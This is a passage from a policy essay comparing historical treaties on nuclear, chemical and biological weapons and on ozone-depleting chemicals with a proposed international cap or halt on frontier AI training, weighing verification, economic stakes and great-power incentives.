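The wording of the convention's ban has aged well because it covers all biological agents that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production, rather than a fixed list that science would outgrow. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that no binding biosecurity treaty mentions synthetic biology, but that lawyers generally read such treaties as covering new technology. An AI treaty could likewise ban systems that nobody can control, and leave the compute cap to an annex that is easier to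 change. But broad wording is much less useful without inspectors, as the Soviet programme showed.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 its members had agreed that rich countries would stop using them almost entirely by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. The world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

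The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading in CFCs with countries outside it. Barrett (2024) argues that each country that joined therefore gave the others more reason to join. A manufacturer in a non-member country can sell to 90% of the market when members account for 10% of it, but to only 10% when they account for 90%. Rich countries have also contributed more than $4 billion to a fund that pays for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals.

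Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that broke the rules got help before punishment. When Russia missed its deadline in the 1990s, donors paid to close its CFC factories. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was making a banned CFC again, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the gas to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell quickly. AI training can't be monitored this way, because it releases nothing that a station in another country could detect.

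Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without new ratifications. This lesser-known rule may be the protocol's most useful feature for AI regulation. A compute cap needs a similar rule, because better training methods let developers build more capable models within the same cap. Governments accepted the rule for refrigerants, but the United States and China would find it much harder to accept for AI.

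### Where the comparisons with AI hold

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business that a ban would end | Little, since power stations stay legal | Little | Little | About $10 billion a year, with substitutes | Far more, with no full substitute |
| Speed of technical change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Very fast |
| Visibility of the inputs | Fairly high | Low, since many have ordinary uses | Very low | High | High for chips, low for methods |
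| Who could do it | A few dozen countries | Most industrial countries | Many countries, perhaps small groups | A few dozen companies | A handful of companies, more each year |
| What came first | Hiroshima | Gas attacks in several wars | Japanese germ attacks on China | A theory, then the ozone hole | Minor incidents and disputed forecasts |

AI looks most like nuclear weapons in that it depends on scarce equipment from a few suppliers, which is the best reason to think inspections could work. Once a model exists, it seems closer to biological weapons, because anyone can copy the file, just as anyone with the right skills can grow a microbe.

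The money at stake is a bigger difference. Nvidia's sales exceeded $200 billion in the year to January 2026, at least seven times annual CFC sales after adjusting for inflation. Scher, who supports a treaty, gets a much larger gap by comparing annual CFC sales of about $10 billion with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock market value. CFC makers could also sell the substitutes, whereas a company that stopped training frontier models would have no similar product to sell instead.

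Civilian and military uses are also easier to tell apart in nuclear technology than in AI. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but AI lacks even that distinction because the abilities that make a model useful for research are largely the ones that would make it dangerous.

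The treaties also differ from a halt to AI in how they are meant to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that states when its goal has been met and the treaty can lapse. The parties did not need such a clause because they did not hope to resume making products such as CFCs or anthrax bombs. Most plans for an AI halt assume that development will restart, so negotiators would have no precedent for the restart terms, which companies care about most. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for restarting.

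### Two readings of the record

Optimists see earlier treaties as proof that the main parts of an AI treaty have all existed somewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents for binding limits with inspections. Scher says more cautiously that the history shows only that an AI treaty would have precedents, not that it would be easy.

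*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for each sector. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and defends it on the grounds that a precedent can be useful because it failed. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for an international nuclear monopoly because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would probably see a compute cap that froze America's lead in chips the same way.

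The sceptics have a stronger argument, which is that no great power gave up anything it still expected to be decisive in any of the four cases. The nuclear powers kept their bombs under the NPT. The United States had already abandoned biological weapons, and the Soviet Union only pretended to. Chemical weapons were of little use to armies that had nuclear ones, and the largest CFC makers were working on substitutes. A cap on frontier training would require two great powers to give up something they still expect to be decisive.

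Scher replies that superintelligence is not a prize in the way a bomb is, because a system that nobody controls would also kill the people who built it. If leaders believed this, the better comparison would be the superpowers' shared fear of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and Finke thinks such fears persuaded governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have found intolerable. Hatz cites a similar view, that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. No AI crisis has yet frightened both Washington and Beijing in that way. If one did, negotiators could finish a text within about three years, judging by three of the four treaties, but that may be too slow given how fast AI was advancing in 2026.
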